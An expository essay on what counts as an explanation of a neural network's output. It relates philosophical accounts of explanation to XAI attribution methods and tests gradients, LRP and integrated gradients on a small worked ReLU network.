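# What Counts as an Explanation of a Neural Network's Output

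## Explanations, networks and the questions to ask of a method

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of computer science that builds methods for explaining why an AI system gave a particular output. Most of these methods deal with neural networks, the programs behind image classifiers, many credit-scoring tools and chatbots. Depending on the method, the user gets a heatmap over a picture, a list of scores, an altered input, a diagram of the network's working parts or a few sentences of English. Researchers call all of these explanations, although they differ in kind. Philosophers were arguing over what an explanation is long before anyone needed to explain a network, and their disagreements bear directly on how to interpret what these methods produce.

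Anyone with a copy of a network can list, in order, every multiplication and addition that led from an input to an output. Few sciences have such complete access to what they study. Yet people still ask why the network decided that there was a cat in a picture. In *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, Buijsman (2023) gives two reasons why the arithmetic doesn't satisfy them: the calculations have no easily understandable meaning, and there are far too many to follow in networks with up to a trillion adjustable numbers. Because of the first reason, even a network small enough to work out on paper would need explaining.

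### A network small enough to check by hand

A neural network consists of simple units. Each unit takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and puts the total through a fixed function before passing it on. A common choice of function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive total unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. During training, a program adjusts the weights little by little until the network's outputs on example data come close to the desired ones.

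The running network has two inputs, two ReLU units and an output that adds the units together:

f(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2)

At the input (2, 1) the first unit gives 3, the second gives 1, and the output is 4.

Many explanation methods rely on the gradient, which is the list of rates at which the output changes when each input changes alone by a tiny amount. Raising x1 from 2 to 2.01 increases both units by 0.01, so the output goes up by 0.02. Raising x2 from 1 to 1.01 increases one unit and decreases the other by the same amount, so the output doesn't change. The gradient at (2, 1) is therefore (2, 0).

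The account so far is complete, but there is another. For inputs that are zero or more, the network's output always equals x1 + max(x1, x2), which is x1 plus the larger input. If x1 is at least as large as x2, both units are active, the two x2 terms cancel, and the sum is 2·x1. If x2 is larger, the second unit gives zero and only x1 + x2 remains.

Both descriptions are correct for every non-negative input, but x2 has a different role in each. At (2, 1), x2 enters the sum twice and cancels out in the description by units, while in the description by maximum it is left out of the sum because it is smaller than x1. The description by units also holds for negative inputs, where the description by maximum can fail. At (1, −3), for example, the network outputs 4, but x1 + max(x1, x2) is 2. Even with only two units and all the arithmetic visible, there are at least two true explanations of why the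 network outputs 4 at (2, 1), and the arithmetic alone gives no reason to prefer either.

### Four accounts of explanation

Hempel and Oppenheim (1948) treat an explanation as an argument in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*. Its conclusion, the explanandum, is a sentence describing what needs explaining. "Explanandum" now also refers to the thing being explained, such as a network giving a particular output for a particular input. The premises, called the explanans, combine general laws with statements of particular conditions. Their opening example is a mercury thermometer placed in hot water. The mercury first drops and then rises, because the glass warms and expands before the mercury does, and mercury expands more than glass. The drop and the rise follow logically from the laws of expansion and the facts about the thermometer.

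Hempel and Oppenheim set four conditions for an explanation: the explanandum must follow deductively from the explanans, the deduction must require a general law, the explanans must be testable, and the explanans must be true. They hold that if later evidence refutes an account that was once well supported, that account was never a correct explanation.

The network's arithmetic nearly fits this pattern. The inputs 2 and 1 are the particular conditions, the formula serves as the law, and 4 follows. It is a stretch to call the formula of one small network a law, but if we allow it, the puzzle disappears too easily, because the full arithmetic and x1 + max(x1, x2) both count as explanations, being equally deductive and equally true here. Deduction can also run in the wrong direction. We can work out an object's height from the length of its shadow and the position of the sun, but, as Buijsman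 remarks, it would be strange to explain the height that way.

Causes can supply the missing direction, and Wesley Salmon built his account of explanation on them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wesley Salmon*, he held that to explain a phenomenon is to exhibit the causal mechanisms responsible for it. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard, 2025) retells his example of a man who takes birth control pills and does not become pregnant. Someone who knew what the pills do, but not whether men can become pregnant, would find the outcome less surprising after learning that the man took them. But the pills don't explain the outcome, because they made no difference to it.

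Philosophers call an explanation ontic when it consists of real parts and causes rather than statements that suit a listener. *The Ontic Account of Scientific Explanation* argues that this notion is needed because a theory that looks only at how people represent the world cannot settle when an explanation succeeds or fails. A theory of explanation must also specify which structures in the world do the explaining. The obvious candidates in the running network are the two units, with their values 3 and 1. Switching the second unit off lowers the output to 3. No unit takes the value 2, the maximum of the inputs, so the description by maximum seems to summarise the network's behaviour rather than its mechanism. This is debatable, though, because the second unit computes how much x1 exceeds x2, which is a kind of comparison.

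Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Scientific Image*, treats explanation as a relation between a theory, a fact and a context, and thinks the whole discussion went wrong by leaving out the context. On his account, an explanation answers a why-question, which sets the fact against a range of alternatives, its contrast class. "Because he was hungry" is a good answer to why Adam ate the apple rather than handing it back to Eve, but not to why he ate the apple rather than some other fruit.

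Context also determines what kind of factor the asker wants. Van Fraassen borrows the case of a fatal car crash in which the physician cites haemorrhage, the barrister a negligent driver, the carriage-builder a defective brake and the town planner tall shrubbery at the bend. These answers do not combine into one larger answer, because the carriage-builder imagines better brakes on the same road, while the planner imagines a clearer road with the same brakes. For van Fraassen, the asker can still choose only among factors that are scientifically relevant.

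His discussion of an omniscient being is the part most relevant to the puzzle about networks. A being that knew everything but had no particular interests would have all the information needed to answer any why-question, but it would have no explanation, because no why-question would arise for it. Someone who has a network's complete arithmetic is in much the same position until somebody asks a more specific question than "why 4?".

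More definite questions have definite answers. The output at (2, 1) is 4 rather than 1, the output at (0, 1), because x1 is 2 and not 0. It is 4 rather than 5, the output at (2, 3), because x2 is 1 and not 3. Comparing (2, 1) with (2, 0) leaves no difference to explain, since the output is 4 at both. Which input "matters" at (2, 1) therefore depends on the point of comparison, and the zero gradient for x2 shows only that tiny changes to x2 don't affect the output.

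A well-known objection to the account is that it puts no limit on what may count as a relevant answer. Naik and Turán (2020) record this objection in *Explanation from Specification* and turn the gap into a design principle. The user specifies what kind of reason is wanted, and the programmer builds a tool to supply it or shows that no such tool is feasible. For a network that classifies molecules, the user might require the reason to be a fragment of the molecule. The user still has to decide what is relevant, but others can inspect that choice. *What Are the Pragmatics of Explanation?* (2020) makes a more basic criticism, rejecting the view that the truth of explanatory sentences shifts with the relevance relation and the contrast that a context selects.

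Achinstein gives the listener a larger role than van Fraassen does. In *The Pragmatic Character of Explanation* (1985), he complains that people on both sides call explanation "pragmatic" without making clear what they mean. His own "illocutionary" theory treats explaining as an act performed in speaking, like promising or warning. He argues that van Fraassen's theory is not genuinely pragmatic by that standard.

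Kim (2018), in *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the goodness criteria and the grasp-ability test*, applies this contrast to AI. Under a non-pragmatic theory, an explanation is judged by whether it is the correct answer to a question, and under a pragmatic theory by whether it is a good answer for a particular explainer to give a particular audience. A researcher who hands a kindergartner a scientific paper on chromosome 21 to explain his brother's Down's syndrome has given a correct but useless explanation. Kim sides with the pragmatists, arguing that explanations of AI are pointless if users cannot understand them, but admits that a false or even hypnotic explanation might serve very well if the aim were only to make doctors trust a diagnosis.

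### What exists, what anyone can know, and what convinces

Two further terms from philosophy help to sort these positions. Ontology is the study of what exists, and a method's ontological commitment is whatever has to exist for its output to be the explanation people say it is. Epistemology is the study of knowledge, and a method's epistemological assumption is what using it assumes about how, and how fully, anyone can know an explanation. For a heatmap that scores each pixel's contribution to the word "cat", the ontological commitment is that each pixel made a definite contribution, and the epistemological assumption is that the method's calculation recovers it. The two can fail separately, and better measurement doesn't help if the pixels made no definite contributions.

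Realism about explanations is the view that an output has a correct explanation whether or not anyone finds or understands it. Salmon is a realist in this sense, and Hempel and Oppenheim are also realists about correctness, although their explanations consist of sentences rather than causes. The pragmatic account holds that something is an explanation only relative to a question, a purpose and an audience. The two views share some ground. Harding and colleagues combine them by requiring real causal dependence and then judging an answer by what the listener already knows. On the realist side, Knoks and Raleigh (2022), in *XAI and philosophical work on explanation*, agree with the philosopher Juan Durán that different audiences need different information, but that this does not affect the structure of a genuine explanation.

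Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the network computes, and plausibility is how convincing it seems to a person. Suppose someone explains the output at (2, 1) by saying that the network adds its inputs and then adds one. This rule is easy to remember and gives the correct output, 4, but it isn't what the network computes. At (3, 1) the rule gives 5 and the network gives 6. Someone who saw only the first case would have no reason to doubt the explanation. Knoks and Raleigh report that critics of XAI in health care call the result "ersatz understanding", the false impression of knowing how a network works.

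A claim that an explanation is faithful must also specify what it is faithful to. Describing the network as computing a maximum is faithful to its outputs on non-negative inputs, but not to the values inside it. Buijsman, who uses the word "fidelity", similarly points out that a heatmap can correctly show which areas of a picture were important for the output without showing why. For example, a person who sees a shovel highlighted will think of a shovel, but the network may have used its colour.

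### Relative to what?

People who say that explanations are "relative" may have any of three things in mind, and only some of them threaten objectivity.

An explanation can be relative to a question or a reference point and still be correct or incorrect. The contrasts with (0, 1) and (2, 3) led to different inputs, but once the asker has chosen a contrast, arithmetic determines the answer. Speed is relative to a frame of reference in the same harmless way.

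An explanation can depend on the analyst's choices. Suppose an analyst scores x2 by increasing it and dividing the change in output by the change in x2. From (2, 1), a step of 0.5 gives a score of 0, a step of 2 gives 0.5, and a step of 4 gives 0.75. The network is the same in each case, and a user who asked how much x2 matters didn't specify a step. If the analyst reports the step and the user cares about changes of that size, the step becomes part of the question. But if the step is a software default that no one noticed, the score partly reflects that default.

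An explanation can also be relative to its audience. In an example from Harding and colleagues, Alice explains her tan by saying that she has just been in Rome. This explanation works for a friend who assumes Rome was sunny, but not for one who knows that it rained all week. The cause of the tan is the same in both conversations, but the answer gives only the first friend the missing information. This is a good reason to adapt the wording to the listener, but not to change the facts.

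Three questions bring these differences out for any particular method:

1. What is the reported thing?
2. What could make it wrong?
3. What changes it while the network stays the same?

These questions have different answers for the two descriptions of the example network. The description by units reports the operations the network carries out, and a single run in which a unit took some other value would refute it. It changes only if the analyst decides to describe the machine at another level, such as that of the chip. The description by maximum reports a rule linking inputs to outputs. One non-negative input with the wrong output would refute it, but values inside the network could not. It also changes with the range of inputs the analyst considers. If x1 is always at least as large as x2, the rule reduces to 2·x1.

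## Two classifications of methods by what they assume

People who invent explanation methods rarely state their ontological commitments, so others have to infer them from the papers or the methods themselves. Two groups of researchers have tried this for a wide range of methods and reached opposite conclusions about layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a popular way of making heatmaps. One group holds that LRP's explanations exist only in human minds, while the other holds that LRP's users assume the explanations are already inside the network.

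### Four paradigms

*Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* (Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) places methods along two axes. The ontological axis runs through three views: that explanations exist whether or not anyone thinks of them, that they exist only as mental constructions, and that only relations exist, so nothing explains an output taken alone. The epistemological axis concerns how much of an explanation anyone can know. Observation and reasoning might reveal all of it, or only what is visible from one standpoint, such as that of a particular science. Or people might know only what their own concepts and preferences construct, or only how one explanation compares with another.

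The positions on the two axes tend to go together. Mattioli and colleagues think this follows logically, since nobody can know an absolute explanation if none exists. That leaves four main combinations, which they call paradigms, a term from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. Logical positivists hold that explanations exist and that we can know them completely. Contemporary realists agree that they exist but think we can study them only from a particular viewpoint. Interpretivists locate explanations in the human mind, so the observer builds the correct one. Postmodernists reject or ignore explanations of single outputs and work only with comparisons.

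To classify a method, the team reads the paper that introduced it and looks for signs in the problem statement, the method's design and the evaluation.

| Paradigm | Problem | Method | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical positivist | A complete definition of the explanation | Follows directly from the definition | Results play no part in the justification |
| Contemporary realist | A description from a limited viewpoint | Serves a specific task | Performance on a task |
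| Interpretivist | What people expect an explanation to be | Imitates human understanding | Human judgement |
| Postmodern | No explicit explanation of single decisions | Compares several inputs or models | Usefulness for changing something outside the model |

Their main illustration is four methods that work backwards from an image classifier's output to produce a heatmap. Plain gradients score each pixel by the gradient of the output with respect to that pixel. Grad-CAM combines gradients with the importance of the network's internal maps of the image. LRP divides the output among the units of each layer in turn until it reaches the pixels. Integrated gradients add up the gradients along the path from a baseline to the actual input. Although the four methods are technically similar, each is assigned its own paradigm.

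| Method | Does an explanation exist? | How do its authors justify it? | Paradigm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | Yes | By the chain rule of calculus | Logical positivist |
| Grad-CAM | Yes | By how well the heatmap locates objects | Contemporary realist |
| LRP | As an idealisation: whatever approximates the output | By visual evidence | Interpretivist |
| Integrated gradients | Only relative to a reference point | By argument, or "pseudo-reasons" | Postmodern |

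Methods that trace an output to training examples rather than pixels also range from positivist to postmodern. Influence functions estimate how the loss (the measure of error) on a test input would change if one training example had counted for slightly more or less. Mattioli and colleagues class influence functions as positivist because they aim to measure each example's true influence, even though they rely on heavy approximations. TracIn adds up the changes in the test input's loss over the training steps that used a given training example. Mattioli and colleagues place it at the postmodern end because it measures influence only relative to the network's arbitrary starting weights.

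This contrast is hard to defend. A rate of change is also a comparison, between the trained network and a slightly different one. And although training could have started from other weights, this network started from one particular set, so the path of its loss from there is a fact about its history. Oddly, the scheme also groups retraining without the example, which is the direct way to measure the example's effect, with the contemporary realist methods, but puts influence functions, which people use to avoid retraining, in the more confident paradigm.

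### Commitments of the method or of the paper

The placements depend a good deal on particular phrases. Mattioli and colleagues quote an intention "to understand the input-output behavior of the deep network" as evidence that integrated gradients ignore explanations of individual decisions. But Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use nearly the same words to describe the aim of earlier work on attribution, including the original paper on plain gradients. By that evidence, plain gradients would also be postmodern. Sundararajan and colleagues state their own problem as attributing a network's prediction to the features of its input, which sounds very much like explaining an individual decision.

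The paper on plain gradients doesn't fit its category well either. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) presents the gradient as a linear approximation to the network near one image. The scheme counts similar language about local approximation as a sign of contemporary realism in the paper on LIME, a method that fits a simple surrogate model near one input. Simonyan and colleagues also turned their heatmaps into boxes around objects and entered a 2013 localisation contest, where they had a top-five error of 46.4% against the winner's 29.9%. The scheme classes Grad-CAM and its predecessor, class activation mapping, as realist because they are tested on locating objects. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015) evaluates class activation mapping on a benchmark from the same series of contests.

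The classification also treats visual evidence unevenly. Such evidence helps to make LRP interpretivist, but SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image, counts as positivist even though the SmoothGrad paper also relies on visual comparison to demonstrate performance. Mattioli and colleagues reply that SmoothGrad's real justification is statistical. If so, the way a method is evaluated is not a reliable sign of its paradigm.

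The scheme therefore mostly records how a method's inventors first presented it, which is useful history. Mattioli and colleagues accept that the boundaries between paradigms are not always clear, that a single paper can mix several, that later researchers may justify a method on other grounds, and that norms about what justifies an explanation can change. They add that sorting methods this way takes more effort than sorting them by technique or application, and may be redundant for everyday development work.

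The procedure is a better guide to what a method assumes than the paper's introduction, because two people who run the same calculation on the same network get the same scores whatever they believe about explanations. Unlike plain gradients, integrated gradients requires a baseline.

### Whether a baseline denies that explanations exist

Sundararajan and colleagues define an attribution as relative to a baseline input. Mattioli and colleagues, who italicise "relative" when quoting this definition, hold that a method that explains an input only by comparison with another does not explain the input itself.

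But the running example suggests that there is something to get right. Integrated gradients always produces scores that add up to the output at the actual input minus the output at the baseline. The network outputs 4 at (2, 1), 0 at (0, 0) and 2 at (1, 1), so the scores for (2, 1) add up to 4 if the baseline is (0, 0) and to 2 if it is (1, 1). Both totals are correct because each measures the change from a different baseline, but a total of 3 would be a mistake in either case.

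Sundararajan and colleagues justify the baseline by how people assign blame. When we blame something on a cause, we implicitly compare what happened with what would have happened without that cause, and the baseline represents the cause's absence. This is close to van Fraassen's point that a why-question needs a contrast. They also note that if the network's output at the baseline is near zero, one can ignore the baseline when interpreting the scores and treat them as dividing up the output itself. They complain that it is hard to tell a network's errors from those of an attribution method, which presupposes that an attribution can be wrong.

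Mattioli and colleagues acknowledge that someone may believe in complete but relative explanations. Their postmodern paradigm therefore groups people who think explanations exist relative to a reference point with those who think there are none. A realist about explanations can belong to the first group.

Their objection to arbitrary baselines is stronger. They argue that using an all-zero baseline does not solve the problem unless the choice is based on the network's training, its use or human interpretation. This is a fair demand, since nobody should read much into scores that would look different under an equally good baseline. But it only requires a reason for choosing the baseline, and has no bearing on whether explanations exist once someone has made that choice.

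Even after the baseline is fixed, realism faces a more serious difficulty, because different routes from the baseline to the input can give different scores. Sundararajan and colleagues chose the straight line partly because they thought certain axioms singled it out. Mattioli and colleagues call this kind of support "discursive", meaning that it rests on argument within a context. Yet the argument could still be refuted, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that other researchers found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. They prove new uniqueness results, each of which singles out the method within a class of attribution methods. Such proofs can't show that a user should want those axioms. If nothing about the network or the user's question favours them, the scores depend partly on a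 convention.

### Can methods from different paradigms be compared?

Kuhn argued that rival scientific paradigms can be incommensurable, meaning that they share no standard by which to judge them. Mattioli and colleagues apply this idea to explanation methods and warn that comparing or validating methods across paradigms may be difficult or even meaningless.

Their example is DeepLIFT, which scores each input by how much it contributes to the difference between the output and a reference output. They call it postmodern because it doesn't explain an input by itself. They argue that using or validating DeepLIFT in science would lead to contradictions, because scientists assume that a network's output for a single sample has an explanation.

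The example works against the claim, because Mattioli and colleagues also discuss DeepSHAP, which combines DeepLIFT with SHAP, a family of methods based on a rule from game theory for dividing a payout. DeepSHAP takes its references from the training data, and they class it as realist because this makes the reference "structurally fixed and not subjective". So DeepLIFT enters the scientific paradigm as soon as someone settles where the reference comes from, and a change that small should not move a method from one world view to another. DeepSHAP's scores are also still relative, since the same network could give different scores for the same input if other training data were the reference. If relative scores are unacceptable in science, then DeepSHAP is unacceptable too.

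Researchers have also compared methods across the paradigms. Sundararajan and colleagues test methods from several of them against the requirement that if an input and its baseline differ in one feature and produce different outputs, that feature should get a nonzero score. In their example, the function is f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), the baseline is 0 and the input is 2. The output rises from 0 to 1, but the function is flat at 2, so the plain gradient there is zero and x gets no credit. A defender of gradients may reasonably reply, in terms both sides understand, that gradients concern only tiny changes and were never meant to account for the whole rise from 0.

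A weaker and more useful claim still holds, namely that a test has to match what people claim for a method. Localisation tests, for example, reward a heatmap for covering the object, but a network may also use the surroundings. Sundararajan and colleagues mention a picture of a cabbage butterfly in which pixels on the leaf received part of the attribution. If the leaf did help the network, a faithful heatmap would score lower for including it.

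The advice on medicine needs the same correction. Mattioli and colleagues hold that medical research within the scientific paradigm is compatible only with methods that were developed or justified within that paradigm, or that agree with its assumptions. This would exclude methods that make explanations depend on the mind. But they also accept that researchers can validate an interpretivist method such as LRP for use in a scientific field, and they cite evaluations of explanations for eye and skin diagnosis as models. If validation in the field is what counts, how a method was originally classified matters little to whether medical researchers can use it.

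It also leaves out choices that matter in practice. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* describes using LRP on networks that classify images of tissue. The researchers combined several LRP rules, with one for the final classification layer and another for the convolutional layers. A pathologist would want to know why they chose this combination and whether another would have highlighted different cells, but can't learn either from the label "interpretivist".

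Medicine may not have a single matching paradigm either. In the doctoral dissertation *The Epistemology of Explainable AI*, Mattioli (2026) points out that clinical practice uses diverse causal models, and examines medical explanation in terms of trust and adequacy as well as causality. Even within one hospital, someone checking whether a network relies on a stain in the slide may need a different method from a doctor deciding whether to order another biopsy, because they have different questions.

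### Lens, mirror and interference pattern

In *Emergent, not Immanent*, Morreale, Serrà and Mitsufuji (2026) argue against three assumptions that they find in most research on explaining AI. These are that the thing to be explained exists within the model, that at least some of it can be discovered, and that the tool and the person looking have a negligible effect on it. They draw on the "agential realism" of Karen Barad, a philosopher with a background in physics, who denies that observer and observed exist as separate things before they meet. Barad builds on the physicist Niels Bohr's argument that whether a quantum object appears as a wave or as a particle depends on the measuring apparatus.

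From this tradition they take three ways of reading a method, each named after an optical effect. In a refractive reading, the tool is a lens that gives a sharp image of something already there. In a reflective reading, it is a mirror that gives a partial or distorted image of something already there. The diffractive reading is named after the bands of light and dark that appear when light passes through two narrow slits, a pattern that depends on the whole arrangement. In this reading, an explanation emerges from the model, the tool, the person and the context together. For example, a heatmap is just coloured pixels until someone adds that the network has learned to associate this region with cats.

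Morreale and colleagues read saliency maps, LRP and influence functions as lenses, and SHAP as a mirror. They read contrastive explanations as diffractive, because the person who asks "why this rather than that?" supplies part of the explanation. They describe the three optics as probes and not as a classification, so one shouldn't treat these placements as final. Still, several of them match the other scheme, where influence functions are positivist and SHAP is realist, categories that mean much the same as lens and mirror respectively. The two schemes differ on LRP.

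Both groups base their readings on real features of the original paper. In *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (LRP), Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) write the output as a sum of terms, one per pixel, and show many heatmaps for the reader to judge. Mattioli and colleagues conclude that the inventors simply assert what an explanation is and then rely on people's visual judgment. Morreale and colleagues take the sum to imply that the network's reasoning exists as a definite distribution of relevance over the pixels, which LRP uncovers without distortion.

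The lens reading fails on the paper's own definition. Bach and colleagues define LRP by a set of constraints, chiefly that the total relevance stays the same from one layer to the next, and they state that algorithms with different results may satisfy them. They give one rule that conserves the total but assigns every input the same sign as the output, so no pixel could count as evidence against the network's decision. They reject its results as unrealistic for many problems. Since several distributions may meet the constraints, the constraints alone don't determine a single distribution that was already there to be found.

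"Mind-dependent" is also a poor label for the method, because the paper includes a test that doesn't depend on anyone's impression of a picture. Using 983 handwritten fours and 1,011 threes, Bach and colleagues inverted pixels according to their LRP scores and recorded the effect on the network's prediction. Some of the high-scoring pixels were in the blank area outside the digit, where a person might not think to look. When the researchers inverted those pixels, the prediction for the correct digit fell quickly. If it hadn't changed, that would have been evidence against the heatmap, however convincing it looked.

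There is also a case for calling LRP postmodern, a third placement, by the same standard that made integrated gradients postmodern. Bach and colleagues want each pixel's contribution relative to a state of maximal uncertainty, in which the classifier favours neither answer, and the field guide *Explainable Deep Learning* (2020) groups LRP with integrated gradients and DeepLIFT as methods that use a reference image supplied by the practitioner. It seems more accurate to say that the analyst chooses a rule and perhaps a reference, the network's weights then determine the scores, and experiments can check some of what people infer from those scores.

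### Interventions that work for everyone

The view that explanations emerge from an encounter makes it hard to explain why some experiments give the same result whoever carries them out. Switching off the second unit of the running network at (2, 1) lowers the output from 4 to 3 whether or not the experimenter accepts Barad's philosophy, and even when a script does it unattended. A realist has a simple explanation for this agreement, which is that the unit was already contributing 1 before anyone touched it.

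A follower of Barad can reply that the apparatus is part of the phenomenon and isn't a matter of opinion, so the result repeats because the arrangement repeats. "Switching off" here means setting the unit to zero, and an experimenter who set it to 2 instead would see the output rise to 5. Somebody also had to choose this unit to intervene on. All of this is true, and it's a good reason to report exactly what an intervention consisted of. But the reply saves the theory by making the result depend on a specified procedure, which a realist can accept as part of the question. The result no longer depends on the person, and the reply gives no reason to think that the unit had no definite role before the intervention.

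The paper's formulas leave room for the same conclusion. Morreale and colleagues write each encounter as δᵢ = D(M, Aᵢ, Hᵢ, Cᵢ), where M is the model, A the apparatus, H the human and C the context. Every term except M carries an index, because the apparatus, human and context vary from one encounter to the next. They offer the mathematics only as a complement to the prose, so it would be unfair to rely on it too heavily, but their notation keeps the model the same across encounters, which is what a realist needs.

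Some of their arguments also make better sense on realist terms. They criticise researchers for grouping internal features of a language model under the label "Michael Jordan" when some of those features respond more strongly to Indiana Jones or to air conditioners. The objection is strong because the label misdescribes the model. They also hold that a candidate explanation gains credibility when different methods repeatedly converge on it. Convergence is good evidence only if the methods are responding to the same thing in the network, rather than merely sharing a step in the calculation.

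Morreale and colleagues are more persuasive about how people interpret a result and who gets to ask the question. To show how tools could support their position, they imagine an interface for a system that generates music from text. A lawyer uses it to find out which training song played the greatest role in a new piece, switching between attribution methods and subsets of the training data until a candidate explanation emerges. They acknowledge that their framework is mainly conceptual and that they present no full empirical case study. The lawyer may well learn from seeing where the methods disagree, and has to decide what "role" should mean. But if it means that the system would not have produced the piece without the song, the answer depends on how training would have gone without that song, and another lawyer asking the same question should get the same answer.

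## Gradients, relevance propagation and integrated gradients on one network

Mattioli and colleagues put plain gradients, LRP and integrated gradients in three different paradigms. All three methods score a network's inputs, so we can run them on the same small example and check how much the differences between the paradigms affect the scores.

### The calculations at (2, 1)

Plain gradients score each input xᵢ by the partial derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ. At (2, 1), these scores are (2, 0), as calculated earlier.

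Gradient times input multiplies each rate by the value of the input:

scoreᵢ = xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ

Multiplying each gradient by its input gives scores of 2 × 2 = 4 and 1 × 0 = 0. This multiplication was first used to sharpen heatmaps, but Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues argue in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) that it also changes what the scores measure, from the output's sensitivity to each input to each input's contribution to the output. Their example is a model that predicts someone's capital in ten years as 1.05·x1 + 10·x2, where x1 and x2 are two investments. The gradient is (1.05, 10), so an investor deciding where to put more money would earn far more from an extra dollar in the second. But if the investor has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, gradient times input shows that the first accounts for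 $105,000 of the final capital and the second for only $10,000.

LRP starts with the output and passes it back layer by layer as "relevance". Under the basic rule, a unit's relevance goes to its inputs in proportion to what each added to the unit's total:

relevance of input i = sum over units j of (xᵢ × wᵢⱼ / zⱼ) × relevance of unit j

Here wᵢⱼ is the weight from input i to unit j, and zⱼ is the unit's total. The output of 4 consists of 3 from the first unit and 1 from the second. The first unit's 3 splits into 2 for x1 and 1 for x2. The second unit's total is 2 − 1, so its relevance of 1 splits into 2 for x1 and −1 for x2. Adding the shares for each input gives (4, 0). This version is called ε-LRP because software adds a tiny number ε to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.

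Integrated gradients also need a baseline b:

scoreᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(b + t(x − b)) dt

The integral is the average gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input, and the formula multiplies each component of that average by the corresponding input's change from the baseline. Both units are active along the whole line from (0, 0) to (2, 1), so the average gradient is (2, 0) and the scores are again (4, 0).

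The baseline (0, 2) gives a different result. For the first two thirds of the line, x2 is larger than x1, so the second unit is off and the gradient is (1, 1). For the last third, the gradient is (2, 0). The average gradient is (4/3, 2/3), and since x1 rises by 2 while x2 falls by 1, the scores are (8/3, −2/3). They add up to 2, which is f(2, 1) − f(0, 2).

Grad-CAM can't run on this example because it needs a convolutional network, the kind that slides small filters across a picture. The last convolutional layer produces a stack of coarse grids called feature maps, and each map records where in the picture a learned pattern appears. Grad-CAM takes the gradient of the class score with respect to every cell of a map and averages them into one weight for that map. It then multiplies each map by its weight, adds the maps together and sets negative totals to zero. The resulting scores belong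 to cells of an internal grid, so reading them as a heatmap of the picture assumes that each cell reflects the part of the picture beneath it. Because negative totals become zero, the heatmap can't show evidence against the class.

### Why three methods agree

Gradient times input, basic LRP and integrated gradients from a zero baseline all gave (4, 0). They would have agreed at other inputs too, because they give the same scores for any network that uses only ReLU units and has no bias terms (constants that a unit adds to its total whatever the input).

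Ancona and colleagues prove the part about LRP. The idea is to show, one layer at a time, that every unit's relevance equals its value multiplied by the rate at which the output changes with that value. This holds at the output, where the rate is 1. Suppose it holds for the units j in some layer, and let aⱼ be a unit's value after the ReLU. The basic rule then gives an input i of that layer the sum over j of

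xᵢ × wᵢⱼ × (aⱼ / zⱼ) × ∂f/∂aⱼ

The ratio aⱼ / zⱼ equals the slope of the ReLU, which is 1 for an active unit and 0 for an inactive one. The sum is therefore xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ by the chain rule, and the same step works for every layer down to the network's inputs.

For integrated gradients, Ancona and colleagues show equality only where the model behaves linearly. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth give a more general proof in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021). Without bias terms, multiplying all the inputs by a positive number multiplies every total in the network by the same number. No unit switches on or off between zero and the input, so the gradient is the same all along that line and its average equals the gradient at the input. They wanted to reduce computation, since integrated gradients usually take about 20 to 300 gradient calculations and a network without bias terms needs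 only one. They also found that removing the bias terms from ordinary networks reduced accuracy surprisingly little in the two areas they tried.

With bias terms the agreement breaks down. Sundararajan and colleagues give two networks that have the same output for every input:

ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2)) and ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2))

At (3, 1), both networks output 1. Gradient times input gives (3, −1) for both, and integrated gradients from zero give (1.5, −0.5). The LRP scores depend on whether the bias term, −1, keeps its share of the relevance. If it does, as in the version Ancona and colleagues analyse, LRP gives (3, −1) for both networks. If LRP redistributes that share to the inputs, the scores are (1.5, −0.5) for the first network and (2, −1) for the second.

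Sundararajan and colleagues count this kind of difference against LRP because they hold that two networks that always behave alike should get the same attributions. That is right if what we want to explain is the output as a function of the input. But someone who favors ontic explanation wants to know how this particular network produced its output, and may reasonably expect two differently built networks to have different explanations.

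### One pair of scores, several claims

Given only the scores (4, 0) for the running network, a reader could interpret the zero for x2 in three ways. With gradient times input, the natural reading is that tiny changes to x2 have no effect at this input. With LRP, it is that x2 contributed 1 through the first unit and −1 through the second, and these cancelled. With integrated gradients, it is that x2 made no difference at any point on the straight line from (0, 0) to the input. All three claims are true of this network, so the reader can't tell from the scores which one is meant.

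The claim about cancelling depends on how the network is built. For non-negative inputs, 2·x1 + ReLU(x2 − x1) has the same output as the running network. At (2, 1), the only ReLU unit in this version that involves x2 is off, so x2 gets zero relevance without any cancelling. The final scores are still (4, 0).

So identical scores can come with different ideas of what an explanation is, and part of the ontological commitment lies in how people read them. In a bias-free ReLU network, LRP and integrated gradients from zero can give every pixel the same score, yet the LRP heatmap would be interpretivist and the integrated gradients heatmap postmodern. The procedure still matters because it determines what the scores would have been with bias terms or another baseline. But readers can't tell from one heatmap which procedure produced it, so they have to be told which claim the scores are meant to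 support.

Setting x1 to zero lowers the output from 4 to 1, because x2 then supplies the 1. The drop is 3, so the 4 in (4, 0) also isn't the amount the output falls without x1, though many people would read it that way. Setting x2 to zero changes nothing, and setting both to zero lowers the output by 4. No pair of scores can match all three drops, because 3 and 0 don't add up to 4.

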